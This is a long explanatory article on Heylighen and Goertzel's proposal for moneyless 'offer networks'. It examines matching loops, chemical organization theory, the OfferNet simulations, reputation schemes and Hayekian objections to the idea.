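# Francis Heylighen's offer networks: matching offers and needs without money

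## What did Heylighen propose, and what was it meant to fix?

An offer network is a proposed public system, run over the Internet, in which people, organisations and machines would list what they can give and what they need. Algorithms would search the listings for combinations that satisfy as many participants as possible, and no money would have to change hands. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the idea in 2014. Francis Heylighen took it up within days and made it the economic side of his much older project, the "global brain".

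Heylighen is a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) and research director of its Center Leo Apostel. According to his university page, *Francis Heylighen*, his research focuses mainly on the origin and evolution of complex organisation, particularly intelligent organisation. He had long regarded the economy as an example of such organisation, and in 1997 he published a paper on the economy as a "distributed, learning control system".

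### The global brain

In *The Global Brain as a model of the future information society*, Heylighen and Lenartowicz (2017) define the global brain as the distributed intelligence that emerges from all human and technological agents as they interact via the Internet. Distributed intelligence is problem-solving ability that many agents have together but none has alone. Heylighen writes in *The Global Brain FAQ*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, that no person, organisation or computer controls the system. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, he traces the metaphor's long history through authors as different as Herbert Spencer, H. G. Wells and Teilhard de Chardin.

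Heylighen (2017), in *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand*, explains what such a brain does by starting from a definition of mind broad enough to cover a person, a program or a whole society. A mind, in this sense, is an autonomous system that gathers information, assesses its situation and then acts to get what it wants. He calls anything that prompts the system to act a "challenge". A challenge may be a problem (an actual or threatened departure from the desired situation), an opportunity (a chance to move closer to it), or a mix of the two. The system's knowledge consists of condition-action rules of the form "if A, then B", such as "if a tiger appears, flee" or "if tired, rest".

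He argues that society fits the definition. Its members count some conditions as good (shelter, drinkable water, peace) and others as bad (pollution, disease, hurricanes). Their know-how is stored in heads, documents, programs and machines, and they act on it by purifying water, building houses and curing the sick, without a king or government directing the whole. A process he calls challenge propagation takes the place of a central executive. An agent deals with as much of a challenge as it can, and the rest becomes a challenge for somebody with different abilities. In his example, you introduce a lonely friend to people you know. They aren't quite the company he hoped for, but they introduce him to others, and so on until he perhaps meets the right person.

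Heylighen's research group, the Global Brain Institute at the VUB, set out to model this on a computer. In the outline in PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain*, challenges travel between agents along weighted links, and a link gains weight whenever an agent benefits from a challenge received through it.

Heylighen applies these ideas to economics by treating opportunities in society as offers of goods or services, and problems as needs, which the 2017 paper mostly calls "demand". He uses the word more broadly than economists, who count a wish only so far as somebody will pay for it. He also wants to count the wishes of people who have no money, and wishes for things that nobody sells, such as friendship, clean air or democracy. His only restriction is that desires should not contradict one another, as when two people want the same property, or when some want to farm a patch of forest and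 others want to save the species living there. This is a large exception, because much of what an economy does is settle rival claims on the same scarce things. He answers that part of the purpose of the intelligence is to find a trade-off or, better, a solution that suits everybody.

### Closed platforms and the TCP/IP analogy

News of a challenge spreads slowly by word of mouth and often misses the person best placed to deal with it. The Internet shortens the search because a posted request can reach anyone at once without losing its details, and software can route it. Heylighen saw the websites of the "sharing economy", through which people rent, lend or give one another rides, rooms and tools, as early and partial attempts at this. Airbnb finds travellers a room for a fee, while Couchsurfing finds them one for free, provided they leave it in a good state. Neighbourhood sites offer lawnmowers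 and drills on the same terms as Couchsurfing.

Heylighen complains about middlemen. The Internet had made many of the old ones redundant. For example, an author could now reach readers without editors, publishers, printers, transport companies and bookshops. Then Uber, Airbnb, Facebook and Apple became new middlemen and took a share of the gains from better coordination. Because they compete, they spend much of their profit on advertising and on locking users in, and they resist attempts to let data pass freely between systems, creating what he calls "silos".

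Heylighen gives the example of a traveller who needs a ride and is willing to let someone stay in her room while she is away. She requests the ride on one website and offers the room on another, each with its own rules and perhaps its own fee, and each reaching a tiny fraction of the people who might respond. Because the guest has no connection with the driver, she earns no credit for the room and still owes for the ride.

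She can already do this with money, by letting the room on Airbnb and paying the driver out of the proceeds. Closed platforms are a serious obstacle to people who want to exchange without money, but a much smaller one to people who use it, because they can earn it on one site and spend it on another. The case against closed platforms therefore depends a good deal on the case against money, which Heylighen describes as the last intermediary that the protocol would have to bypass.

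The platforms charge fees, but they also supply the rating systems, safe payment and partnerships with insurers that let strangers trust each other, according to a summary of an event on the collaborative economy by Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank. An open network would need another source for these services.

Heylighen's remedy is a universal protocol, a common set of rules that anyone could use to state any offer or need. He expects one to emerge because of how the Internet developed. In the 1980s, he recalls, it was very hard to move a document between local networks inside organisations, bulletin boards such as The Well, commercial services such as CompuServe and academic networks such as Bitnet. TCP/IP, the rules by which computers on the Internet exchange data, joined these networks together, and those that didn't adopt it lost their users. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee's standards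 for addressing and formatting web pages similarly prevailed over rivals such as Gopher and WAIS. Heylighen thinks the friction between incompatible sharing sites creates a "selective pressure" for a further protocol, which would absorb or replace them all.

This assumes that offers are enough like data packets. TCP/IP carries all data in the same way, whatever the content, but the software of an offer network has to interpret what people write. It must recognise, for example, that one person's "lift to the airport" matches another's "spare seat on Tuesday". Heylighen grants that the protocol would need a precise and unambiguous form for everything that anyone might offer or request, and that this will be hard.

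Businesses have some experience of this difficulty. A forum post, *Conversation for action*, counts at least 14 competing standards for dealings between customers and suppliers, starting with EDI (electronic data interchange, which lets firms' computers exchange orders and invoices). It quotes Fred van Blommestein's doctoral thesis on the high investment and staff time that each such connection requires. Heylighen had also met the problem with a much more modest standard, which would let web servers adjust the links between their pages according to use. In his FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web, he expected agreement even on that to be "fraught with technical, economical and political problems".

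The silos Heylighen objects to grew up on top of TCP/IP and the Web, after both had become standard. Those protocols evidently did not stop firms from building closed systems that use them, and his analogy to them gives no reason to think a protocol for offers would.

### The case against money

Heylighen accepts that markets coordinate. When demand for a commodity exceeds supply, its price rises, suppliers produce more, and the price falls. This loop, called negative feedback, corrects deviations without a planner. But it requires a common unit for prices, which Heylighen sees as the source of the trouble.

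A price is a single number, while offers differ in size, ease of use, beauty, sustainability and social impact. Prices put everything in a total order, meaning that for any two things, either one ranks above the other or they tie. Heylighen argues that human preferences form only a partial order, in which some pairs have no fixed ranking and a person's preference between them depends on context. Some things that people value greatly, such as love or clean air, have no price because people cannot transfer them to one another.

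This seems right about value, but it is less clearly an objection to money. The price of a loaf is what the baker will accept for it, not a measure of everything bread is worth to people, and a buyer with very complicated values must still decide whether to pay it. Heylighen also rejects the obvious fix of having several currencies for different kinds of value, as in Dirk Helbing's "qualified money". He thinks people would never agree on the list of values, so the world would end up with incompatible systems again.

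People can also accumulate money without limit. Someone who has eaten enough gains nothing from more food, but twice the money buys twice as many things. For this reason, Heylighen argues, money has pushed aside values that are harder to count or store, and for many people it has become its own reward. Money also becomes concentrated, because the rich invest their surplus in property, stocks or innovations and get richer, while the poor cannot afford the education or health care that would raise their income, and an unexpected problem can start a spiral of debt. This argument about concentration requires only that each extra euro buys as much as the last. It holds even though, as an economist would point out, money has diminishing returns, since an extra thousand euros matters less to a millionaire than to a poor person.

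People who fall ill or lose their work need more medical care, housing and transport than people who live comfortably on their savings. But a need counts as market demand only when somebody can pay to meet it, so demand may fall just as need rises, and the feedback loop that should increase supply never starts. Speculation causes the opposite problem by creating demand without need. People buy something because they expect its price to rise, their buying pushes the price up, others take this as confirmation, and the bubble grows until it bursts.

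Heylighen also points to externalities, the effects of a deal on people who are not party to it. For example, a farmer might sell land to a company that will build a factory. Both are satisfied, but the neighbours get noise, pollution and traffic, along with some jobs. A school on the same land might have done the community more good, but it would not get the land if it bid less than the company. Governments try to correct such outcomes with taxes and subsidies. Heylighen considers these too coarse to account for local differences and too confined to single countries to deal with problems like global warming.

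Most of these are familiar criticisms of markets and unequal wealth, and removing money would not necessarily solve them. Land and houses can also be concentrated in a few hands. The factory's noise would disturb the neighbours whether the company bought the farm with euros or traded tractors for it. Barter also doesn't help people who have nothing to trade. Heylighen recognised this last problem, which explains much of what he changed in Goertzel's scheme.

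### Where the idea came from

Goertzel predicted that technological abundance would make money obsolete before he had a mechanism to replace it. Hibbard (2012) replied to an article making that prediction in *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money*. He thought that at least three things would keep their economic value, beginning with "intelligent matter". Goertzel later proposed a mechanism in the essay "Beyond Money", published in H+ Magazine. The programme of the AGI Society's *Workshop on Synthetic Cognitive Development and Integrated-Distributed Agency (IDA)*, where he lectured on offer networks in 2015, dates the essay to 26 March 2014.

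Heylighen and Goertzel had founded a Global Brain Group together in 1996, and by 29 March they were discussing the essay by email. Their exchange appears below a message from the governance researcher Shann Turnbull in *Beyond Money* (Turnbull, 2014). Heylighen was interested but wary. He wanted to understand such a complex system mathematically, and then simulate it, before anyone built it. He suggested starting from chemical organization theory, a formalism in which inputs turn into outputs as in a chemical reaction (a + b → c + d + e). Goertzel was not sure that the analogy went far enough, and admitted he had not thought in detail about the matching algorithm.

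Others on the list had doubts. A colleague who signed as Weaver could not see how swaps of hamburgers and programming hours would scale up to making silicon chips or building a highway. Turnbull saw the proposal as a variation on LETS, the local exchange trading schemes that already existed in hundreds of places. He cited a Bank of England research paper on electronic barter, which argued that money arose because it reduces the information people need to trade, and that it would survive cheap computing for the same reason.

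Goertzel's chapter, also called "Beyond Money", appeared in 2015 in a book he edited with Ted Goertzel. On 4 December 2015, he and Heylighen spoke in Brussels at the Global Brain Institute's *Workshop on Offer Networks and Sharing Economy* (2015). Heylighen's talk had the same title as his first paper, which the announcement listed as in press, but the journal issue containing it is dated January 2017. His second paper came out first. He presented its main ideas on 29 April 2016 in a seminar, *The Offer Network Protocol* (2016), and the paper itself, *The offer network protocol* (2016), went online on 21 December. It gives the scheme a mathematical basis, using the chemical formalism he had suggested at the start, and a roadmap for building it. SingularityNET's *Offer Network* (2018) later introduced a software project as the continuation of the Brussels workshop.

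SingularityNET's *Decentralized computing in OfferNet(s)*, by the developers of that software, credits Goertzel with the idea and Heylighen with developing it further within global brain research. According to Heylighen, the idea addressed a weakness of ordinary barter, which needs two people who each have exactly what the other wants. Such pairs are rare. Goertzel proposed writing every proposal as a rule A → B, "given A, someone will provide B", regardless of who made it, and having software look for chains of rules that form a loop. For example, the traveller's guest might have no car but teach the piano, and the driver might want piano lessons. The three can then trade in a circle, although the traveller could not have bartered with either of the others alone.

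Heylighen supplied the theory around this, in which the search for loops is the thinking of a global brain, and proposed a protocol as universal as TCP/IP. If every offer is conditional, people with nothing to give get nothing, and without money to make up the differences, exact matches are hard to find. So Heylighen added gifts, wanting a surplus of unconditional offers to make the system more flexible. He also added a reputation score, which records how much and how well each agent has contributed, to discourage people who only take.

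Heylighen did not expect any of this soon. In the first paper, he described the offer network as "little more than a promising idea", to be tested in small local experiments with Goertzel's group and others. He thought existing technology would in principle suffice, but full deployment was likely to take "many years, if not decades" of research and development, and replacing the capitalist economy would take longer still. Until then, people could still offer money in the network as one of many ways to meet someone's condition.

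## How would the network match offers with needs, and does the search scale up?

An offer network stores all its information as rules. In Heylighen's notation, an exchange or a recipe has the form a → b, and a need is a rule with a blank on the left, "? → b", meaning "what would it take to get b?" Each rule has a strength between 0 and 1. The strength of know-how reflects how well it has worked before, and the strength of a need reflects how much it matters compared with other needs. Heylighen does not explain what would stop people from giving all their needs the highest strength.

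### Working backwards from a need

Software can match offers with needs by two methods, both long established in AI. Backward chaining starts from a need. The program looks for a rule that produces the needed item and checks whether somebody offers what that rule requires. If nobody does, it looks for rules that would produce the missing items, and repeats this until it reaches things that people offer. Forward chaining starts from an offer and applies rules until they yield something that somebody wants. Heylighen would use it to find uses for waste, such as turning the seeds left over from winemaking into grape seed oil and then food.

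He illustrates backward chaining with a party. The host wants live piano music and picks "classical" from a list of genres. The network contains the rule pianist + piano + playing → live piano music, so the software breaks the request into three smaller needs: a classically trained pianist, that person's willingness to play, and a piano. It finds a pianist who lives two blocks away, is free at the time and has friends among the guests, and it points out that there will be free food and drink. One guest will lend a piano if somebody can move it, which creates a need for a truck. Another guest has a truck and will drive it if somebody helps load the piano. Once the software finds a volunteer, the party can go ahead without anyone paying.

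Some requirements are hard constraints, which every solution must meet, such as a truck large enough to hold the piano. Others are soft constraints, which a solution can meet to varying degrees, such as how well the pianist plays or how far away the truck is. The software uses hard constraints to exclude candidates and soft constraints to rank the rest. It then sends requests to the pianists in ranked order until one accepts.

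The party is an easy case because most of the helpers are guests or their friends, and they want it to go well. The rules identify what the host needs, but the helpers provide most of it out of goodwill. A stranger with a truck would probably want something in return, and the software would then have to find that too.

### The vocabulary problem

The network can't match offers with needs without the precise, universal format that Heylighen had called for. He considered ordinary language too vague and ambiguous, and wanted an ontology, which in computing means a formal system of categories. He acknowledged that ontologies take a long time to build and existed for relatively few domains.

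Parts of such a vocabulary exist. In Valueflows' *Offers and Requests (Proposals and Intents)*, a proposal can state an offer and what is wanted in return, including combinations. For example, a farm might offer weekly boxes of vegetables for some money plus some work. This standardises the form of an offer, but people must also agree on how to describe its content. The forum post *Hard vs loose specs for Offers and Wants and beyond* recounts a meeting with a mutual aid network in Madison, Wisconsin, which described its offers and wants in much looser terms than the post's authors were using.

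Heylighen thought a rudimentary offer network might run on the Web of Needs, an Austrian research project. Kleedorfer, Busch and colleagues (2016) compare the existing Web to a market where customers walk around searching the goods on display. They propose letting customers publish their needs as well. Research Studios Austria's *Web of Needs in a Nutshell* describes needs and offers as documents of equal status, written in a common modelling language, which independent matching services would collect and compare. Anyone could run a matching service, so no single platform would control the market. It is unclear whether Heylighen's group ever ran its planned experiments, or how far the Web of Needs got beyond its prototypes.

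Since then, language models have made the vocabulary problem much easier. They can compare two descriptions in ordinary words, translate either into a formal record, and prompt users for missing details. Heylighen partly anticipated this when he suggested that deep learning could produce "fuzzy ontologies", whose categories allow partial membership. A network no longer seems to need a complete catalogue of everything people might trade before it starts. But a model cannot settle details that people have not yet decided, such as whether "help in the garden" includes cutting down a tree. Somebody has to decide, and a chain of exchanges between strangers may need many such decisions before it can go ahead.

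### Exchange loops

An invented example shows how much Goertzel's loops could improve on direct barter. Suppose 1,000 people trade 100 kinds of goods, and each person offers one kind and wants another, both chosen at random. One of them offers honey and wants a bicycle. For a direct swap, she needs someone who offers a bicycle and wants honey. About 1 person in 100 offers a bicycle, and about 1 in 100 of those wants honey. She can therefore expect about 0.1 such partners among the other 999 people, so she will probably find none.

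Suppose a woman offers honey and wants a bicycle. In a three-person loop, one person gives her a bicycle and another takes her honey. The loop closes if the person giving the bicycle wants what the person taking the honey offers. There are about a million ways to choose the other two people, and all three goods have to match, each with a chance of about 1 in 100.

| People in the loop | Ways to choose the others | Chance that all the goods match | Loops she can expect |
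|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 3 | about 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |
| 4 | about 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 10 |

Each extra person in a loop multiplies the expected number of loops by ten, because there are ten people for every kind of good. With 10,000 kinds of goods instead of 100, each extra person would divide the number by ten, and longer loops would be even rarer than direct swaps. Broad categories therefore produce more loops than precise ones, but people in those loops get something that is not quite what they wanted. It would help if people listed several offers and several wants, but real wants also cluster. If many people want a flat in the city centre and few have one to give, no arrangement of loops will satisfy them all.

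Someone also has to choose which loops to complete, because many of them share members. The 1,000 people in the example would form about 2,500 possible four-person loops, but each person has only one item to give, so they could complete at most 250. A computer can find the best set quickly if only direct swaps are allowed, or if loops can be any length, though some of those loops may contain hundreds of people. The case that matters in practice, where loops of three or more people are allowed up to a fixed limit, is much harder. Computer scientists call it NP-hard, and no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the numbers grow.

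Loop length is limited because one person who fails to deliver breaks the whole loop. If each person delivers 95% of the time, independently of the others, a direct swap succeeds about 90% of the time, a four-person loop 81% and a ten-person loop 60%. When a loop breaks halfway, somebody may have given something away and received nothing. Software alone cannot rule this out. *A Case for a Currencyless Economy Based on Bartering with Smart Contracts* (2020) cites a paper by Pagnia and Gartner on the impossibility of fair exchange without a trusted third party.

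Kidney exchange programmes handle these difficulties routinely. A patient's relative may be willing to donate a kidney but have an incompatible blood or tissue type. The programmes pool such patient-donor pairs and look for loops in which each donor's kidney goes to the patient in another pair. They commonly limit loops to two or three pairs, because surgeons usually operate on everyone in a loop at about the same time so that no donor can back out once his own relative has received a kidney. A central computer chooses the loops, and for pools of hundreds of pairs it can usually find the best set, even though the problem is NP-hard.

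Kidney exchange programmes are good evidence that loops can work without money, but their setting is unusually favourable. They deal in a single kind of good, doctors can test whether a kidney is compatible with the patient, and hospitals vouch for the people involved. Nearly every country also forbids the sale of kidneys, so the loops do not have to compete with paid sales.

### Cycles that sustain themselves

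Even a perfect set of loops settles only one round of trading. To continue, an economy must also replace what it uses up. The abstract of *The offer network protocol* proposes matching algorithms that find "self-sustaining subnetworks" in which every resource consumed is also produced. In his other paper, Heylighen bases the same idea on chemical organization theory, which he had suggested to Goertzel in 2014. In this formalism, each rule counts as a reaction.

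*Chemical Organization Theory* (Peter and Ibrahim, 2026) defines the theory's two central properties of a set of resources. A set is closed if reactions that use only its resources produce nothing outside it. It is self-maintaining if all the reactions that can run within it can run at positive rates without a net loss of any of its resources. In symbols, some list of these rates, v, must satisfy (S · v)ᵢ ≥ 0 for every resource i in the set, where the matrix S records how much of each resource each reaction makes or uses. A set with both properties is called an organization.

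A simplified vineyard shows how the test works:

- compost → grapes, at rate v₁
- grapes → wine + residue, at rate v₂
- residue → compost, at rate v₃

The set of all four resources is closed, because no rule produces anything outside it. Compost changes at the rate v₃ − v₁, grapes at v₁ − v₂, residue at v₂ − v₃ and wine at v₂. If all three reactions run at the same rate, the amounts of compost, grapes and residue stay constant and wine accumulates, so the set is also self-maintaining and therefore an organization. Without the last rule, the set is still closed, but compost changes at −v₁, so it runs out however slowly the vineyard uses it, and the set is no longer self-maintaining.

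In the full version, wine accumulates while nothing else declines, but only because the rules leave out sunlight, rain and the winegrower's work. Peter and Ibrahim represent an outside supply as a reaction with no inputs, which suits sunlight well. Work is different because somebody has to decide to do it. If growing grapes requires work, the cycle fails the test unless another rule supplies that work, and the mathematics cannot show that anybody will agree to such a rule.

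Even when every rule is in place, the test shows only that suitable rates exist. In one of Peter and Ibrahim's examples, a model of HIV infection, healthy cells, infected cells and two kinds of immune cells together form an organization. But when they simulated the model with particular rates and introduced immune cells into an infected system, the immune cells eventually died out and the infection remained. Similarly, a recycling scheme in an offer network could balance on paper but fail because the compost arrives a month late.

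Heylighen writes that chemical organization theory demonstrates that full recycling is achievable, because a network of reactions tends to organise itself into a self-sustaining part. Heylighen, Beigi and Veloz (2024), in *Chemical Organization Theory as a General Modeling Framework for Self-Sustaining Systems*, similarly describe organizations as "attractors", or states towards which a network moves. But an organization need not be productive. In the vineyard without composting, everything eventually becomes wine and residue. These two form a closed set in which no reaction runs and nothing declines, so they count as an organization even though production has stopped. A tendency towards organizations therefore does not guarantee that an economy will keep producing what people need.

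Finding organizations also becomes harder as the network grows. Four resources form 16 possible sets, while 40 form about a trillion. A standard method called linear programming can check one set, but checking every set soon becomes impossible. Peter and Ibrahim describe methods that avoid most of this work and report an analysis of 414 published models of the cell cycle. An economy would have far more resources than these models, but a network could be useful without finding every self-sustaining set.

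### The OfferNet simulations

The developers of OfferNet tested part of the search around 2018. OfferNet was software written for SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI services that Goertzel helped to found. They wanted to know whether one program should search the whole network or each agent should search its own surroundings. SingularityNET's *Implementation* explains that a central search can find the best overall set of exchanges, but it needs complete information and may take so long that people stop waiting. A local search looks only for a result that is good enough.

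SingularityNET's *Experiment #1* reports 1,554 simulations, with between 50 and 800 agents in the runs it lists. The developers planted a chain of matching offers and needs among the agents and added one agent whose offer and need would close the chain into a loop. They also scattered random offers through the network to make the search more realistic. Both versions of the software first linked similar items and then looked for the planted loop.

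The success of the local search depended on how the agents were connected. In some runs the developers linked them at random, and in others they used a "small-world" network, in which any agent could reach any other in about ten steps or fewer. They limited each search to 5, 10 or 30 steps from its starting point. In the small-world networks, 10 steps were enough to find the loop, but 5 sometimes were not. In the random networks, searches of 5 or 10 steps did not cover everything, and even 30 did not guarantee success. A local search can therefore miss an exchange that exists, and a deeper search may take much longer.

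Local search was slightly faster than central search when the network had few links, but slower above roughly a million links. The developers nevertheless concluded that central search "is not feasible for graphs with large number of nodes". They reasoned that many algorithms of this kind slow down exponentially as the network grows, and that a real offer network would have at least millions of nodes and tens of millions of links.

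Simulations with at most 800 agents cannot establish this, and the trend they did find was the opposite. In favour of local search, the developers added up the running times of all the agents' searches, but agents in a real network could search simultaneously, and each might wait much less than the total. But the million-link threshold may have little relevance to real economies, where a good is seldom similar to a fifth of everything else on offer, as items in the model can be. In SingularityNET's account of the model, each item is just a number between 0 and 1, and the software links items whose numbers are close. If the numbers are spread evenly and a difference of up to 0.1 counts as close, about 19% of all pairs are linked, and some 3,000 items produce nearly a million links.

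The central program was also basic, comparing every item with every other. Because the items were so simple, it could have sorted them and compared only neighbouring values. Search engines similarly use indexes to avoid comparing a query with every page. In kidney exchange, central search can handle the harder task of choosing between competing loops, at least for hundreds of pairs. It is still unknown whether it could do so for millions of people with varied goods.

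The simulations left out much of what makes the problem difficult. They had no real users, and each exchange involved one offer and one need, so they couldn't represent even the party that needs both a pianist and a piano. The software also didn't carry out any exchanges. The developers planned to add this later and expected it to require negotiation, because loops would overlap and people would have to confirm that an approximate match was acceptable.

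The developers intended offer networks to become an alternative to payment in SingularityNET's own digital tokens. One medium-term goal was to find out which exchanges between AI services would work better with offer networks than with tokens. A second experiment was to test whether reusing links left by earlier searches could make searches faster. The project's introduction is dated 17 November 2018, and its documentation lists this experiment as not yet carried out. It is unclear whether the developers ever ran it.

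## Could gifts and reputation do the work of money?

People who trade with money don't need goods of equal value. If a bicycle is worth more than twenty jars of honey, the person offering the honey can pay the difference. Heylighen concedes that without money "to absorb the differences", exact matches will be very hard to find, even with software that searches for long loops. He therefore wants the system to have some flexibility, which he hopes gifts can provide.

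### Gifts as slack

Heylighen follows anthropologists who observed that communities without money rely on gifts rather than barter, which most people suppose came before money. Someone with a spare item gives it unconditionally to someone who needs it.

An invented example shows how this would help an offer network. A baker will give bread for a haircut, a hairdresser will cut hair for an evening's babysitting, and a babysitter will work for a bicycle. The baker has no bicycle to complete the loop. If a neighbour lists an old one for free, the babysitter takes it, the hairdresser gets the babysitting, and the baker gets the haircut and can give the bread to anyone who needs it.

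Kidney exchange is good evidence that this can work. Some people donate a kidney to a stranger and ask for nothing in return. The stranger's relative then donates to a patient in another pair, and so on, so the chain never has to close. Surgeons don't have to operate on everyone at once, because each patient receives a kidney before their relative gives one. If a donor backs out, the next pair doesn't get the kidney they expected, but they still have one to trade. In one American chain in 2011, a single gift led to 30 transplants.

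Heylighen also suggests that people who have nothing to offer yet could live on gifts while they acquire skills or equipment, and give something back later.

### Reputation as a substitute for memory

Gifts attract free riders. In a small community, people know roughly who has given what. Generous members gain prestige, and others readily help them. Members who only take lose standing until nobody gives them anything. Children and old or ill people keep their standing, because their neighbours know why they can't reciprocate. No one could keep track of a world economy in this way, so Heylighen wants software to keep the record. A person's score would rise with the quantity and quality of what they offer, and a high score would make it easier to get what they ask for.

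Some economists describe money as a primitive form of memory, since a banknote you have earned is evidence that you gave somebody something. In theory, a complete public record could do the same job, which supports Heylighen's idea. But people who spend money have less of it afterwards. In the small communities Heylighen describes, people who take more than they give lose reputation. In his account of the software, they lose it for abusing the network or for harming things that others value, such as clean air, but he mentions no loss for ordinary requests. If ordinary requests don't lower reputation, a generous surgeon could make unlimited requests, and reputation scores would do little to ration scarce goods. Lowering the score with each request would make it very like a bank balance.

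A reputation score would differ from money in useful ways if nobody could inherit it or lend it at interest. But it would put a surgeon's work and a pianist's on a single scale, which was one of Heylighen's complaints about prices. People with high scores would also get more resources, which they could use to earn even higher scores.

People also have a reason to fake a score that brings material benefits. Friends can report gifts that never took place and praise one another for them, and someone with a ruined score can return under a new name. Heylighen points out that reputation systems already keep sellers honest in online marketplaces and encourage good work from volunteers on collaborative sites. These systems work fairly well, despite many fake reviews. But in a marketplace the seller delivers for money, and the ratings mainly help buyers choose whom to pay. In an offer network, the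 score would often be the main reason to deliver. Identity checks and confirmation from recipients would stop the crudest frauds but reduce privacy. Excusing sick people from contributing, as a village does, would reduce it further, because the system would need to know who was sick.

### Where the surplus would come from

Heylighen expects the gifts to come from altruism, information and cheaper production. People already give to charity, volunteer, and fund projects in return for a symbolic token. They also share information, which they can copy for free, so Wikipedia can serve the whole world on donations and voluntary work. These gifts are too small to supply an economy. Americans, who are generous by international standards, give about 2% of GDP to charity, and shared information doesn't replace physical goods, such as the ingredients for a free recipe.

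Cheaper production would have to provide most of the rest, and this part of the argument depends on forecasts. Heylighen expects robots, 3D printers and solar power to make physical goods and energy very cheap. He relies on the writer Jeremy Rifkin's prediction that marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit once the equipment exists, would fall almost to zero. He concludes from this that offers will greatly exceed demand within "a couple of decades".

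Rifkin wrote that the capitalist era was passing "not quickly, but inevitably", in a passage quoted in Prospect's *The zero marginal cost society*. In Truthout's *The Leap to Biosphere Consciousness and Collaboration*, he predicted that by 2020 people would share 3D-printed products by sending them in driverless vehicles, powered by renewable energy at almost no marginal cost. Nothing like this existed on a large scale in 2020. According to *Near zero marginal cost societies and impact why we work*, he also believed that most energy would be nearly free within 25 years, a period that has not ended.

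Even if marginal costs do fall, somebody has to pay for the equipment. Heylighen allows for this by placing abundance after investors have recovered their costs, but machines wear out and need replacing. City-centre land and a nurse's attention will also stay scarce however cheap printing becomes. Moreover, matching matters most while goods are scarce, when people have few to give away. In an age of abundance, Heylighen writes, demands can be "trivially satisfied", so hardly anyone would need clever matching.

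### A universal basic offer

Heylighen would use redistribution to meet any needs that altruism and free information leave unmet. He objects to the common proposal of a universal basic income, an unconditional payment to every citizen, because people could spend the cash on drugs, alcohol or guns. He instead proposes a "universal basic offer" of what people need for a decent life, such as food, shelter, medical care and education. Alcohol, fashion and jewellery would be available only on stricter conditions.

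Studies of payments to poor households have mostly found that recipients do not spend more on alcohol or tobacco, so the worry that people would misspend cash seems overstated. A better argument for the basic offer is that needs differ. Someone with kidney failure needs far more care than an equal share of cash would buy, and many countries already provide health care and schooling directly.

Somebody would have to decide what counts as basic, and whether that includes a telephone, a bus pass or a flat near one's parents. Heylighen rejected multiple currencies because he thought people would never agree on which values to include, and they would probably disagree about a list of basics too. Governments make such decisions all the time, so it can be done, but it would bring politics into the matching. The list would also be hard to enforce, because someone could take free food and easily swap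 it for whisky through the offer network.

At first, the government would collect a tax in money, use it to buy the basic goods and offer them through the network. Heylighen suggests that the tax could later become a "community service", in which those with more than they need supply something basic that they are good at producing. For example, a building firm might build some social housing for free alongside the property it sells.

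A tax in money is simpler than compulsory service. A jeweller can pay the tax without learning to build, but she may have no basic good to contribute as a service. With compulsory service, the authorities would also have to decide how many hours of a dentist's work equal one flat. Heylighen would prefer the service to be voluntary, motivated by reputation, enthusiasm for a cause and game-like software. The authorities would then not need to compare different kinds of work, but nothing would ensure enough housing.

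### What prices tell people

Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge needed to make the best use of resources is scattered among people who each know a little about their own circumstances. If we had all the relevant information and knew everyone's preferences and all the available means, finding the best use would be a matter of calculation. Prices let people respond to what others know without having to learn it. In Hayek's example, a valuable new use for tin raises its price, and people elsewhere use less tin without knowing why. Heylighen accepts that a rising price leads people to save a scarce resource or replace it.

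A common currency also reduces the number of exchange rates traders need. One hundred goods form 4,950 pairs, each with its own rate, but if one of the goods serves as money, 99 prices are enough. *Graphical Exchange Mechanisms* (2015), a mathematical analysis of trading systems, stresses "the urgency of appointing *some* money", whether a commodity or a state-backed currency.

Defenders of offer networks can reasonably reply that nobody has to collect everyone's knowledge in advance, because people post their own offers and needs. Software can easily handle thousands of exchange rates and even calculate something like a price. Suppose there are 10 tonnes of tin. Solder makers want 6 tonnes and canners want 6, and the strengths of their needs are 0.9 and 0.5 per tonne respectively. A program that maximises the total need it satisfies gives 6 tonnes to the solder makers and 4 to the canners.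 An eleventh tonne would go to the canners and add 0.5 to the total, which mathematicians call the "shadow price" of tin.

Now a battery maker wants 5 tonnes, with a strength of 0.7. The program gives 6 tonnes to the solder makers, 4 to the battery maker and none to the canners, and the shadow price rises to 0.7. The canners can see from the higher shadow price that tin has become scarcer, much as they would from a market price, although no money has changed hands.

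But the program can add up these strengths only if 0.7 means the same for everyone, and Heylighen's case against money was that values do not fit on a single scale. Goertzel's first idea for a matching algorithm, in the emails below Turnbull's message, also needed such a scale. He would score a set of exchanges zero if anybody had to do something unwillingly. Otherwise, he would add up the weights that all participants put on what they would give and receive.

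Market prices also discourage exaggeration, because a canner who claims to need tin desperately has to pay accordingly. If people give up nothing by making a claim, everyone has a reason to enter a strength of 1. Reputation could discourage exaggeration if each claim used some of it up, but that would again make it work like money.

Recent AI has reopened the debate about Hayek's argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI can record local knowledge that used to be tacit (hard to put into words) and help people process far more information. Both would help an offer network, which needs explicit rules. Heylighen expected some of the less common rules to stay in people's heads. However, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, which is nearly the opposite of what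 Heylighen hoped for.

In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning but maintains that Hayek's argument survives. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* explains that Hayek was concerned with different kinds of knowledge, not only with how quickly a planner could collect it. The AI company Thinking Machines similarly described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" in a statement that DBx (2026) quotes from the Wall Street Journal.

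This is a stronger objection to central planning than to an offer network, because the network's users can post only what they want to exchange and keep what they know to themselves. But users still need to know when to change their plans. A canner who could manage with less tin has little reason to try until she learns that tin is scarce.

### Chips, highways and vaccines

David Weinbaum, who signed as Weaver in the 2014 emails, thought the proposal combined two problems. The mathematical problem was to replace money's single dimension of value with an open-ended number of dimensions and define how to compare things within them. The other was to build an economy on this basis that worked at least as well as the existing one. He gave the example of a laboratory developing an Ebola vaccine. Such projects can involve thousands of people and require budgets, legal work, risk-taking and long-term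 planning.

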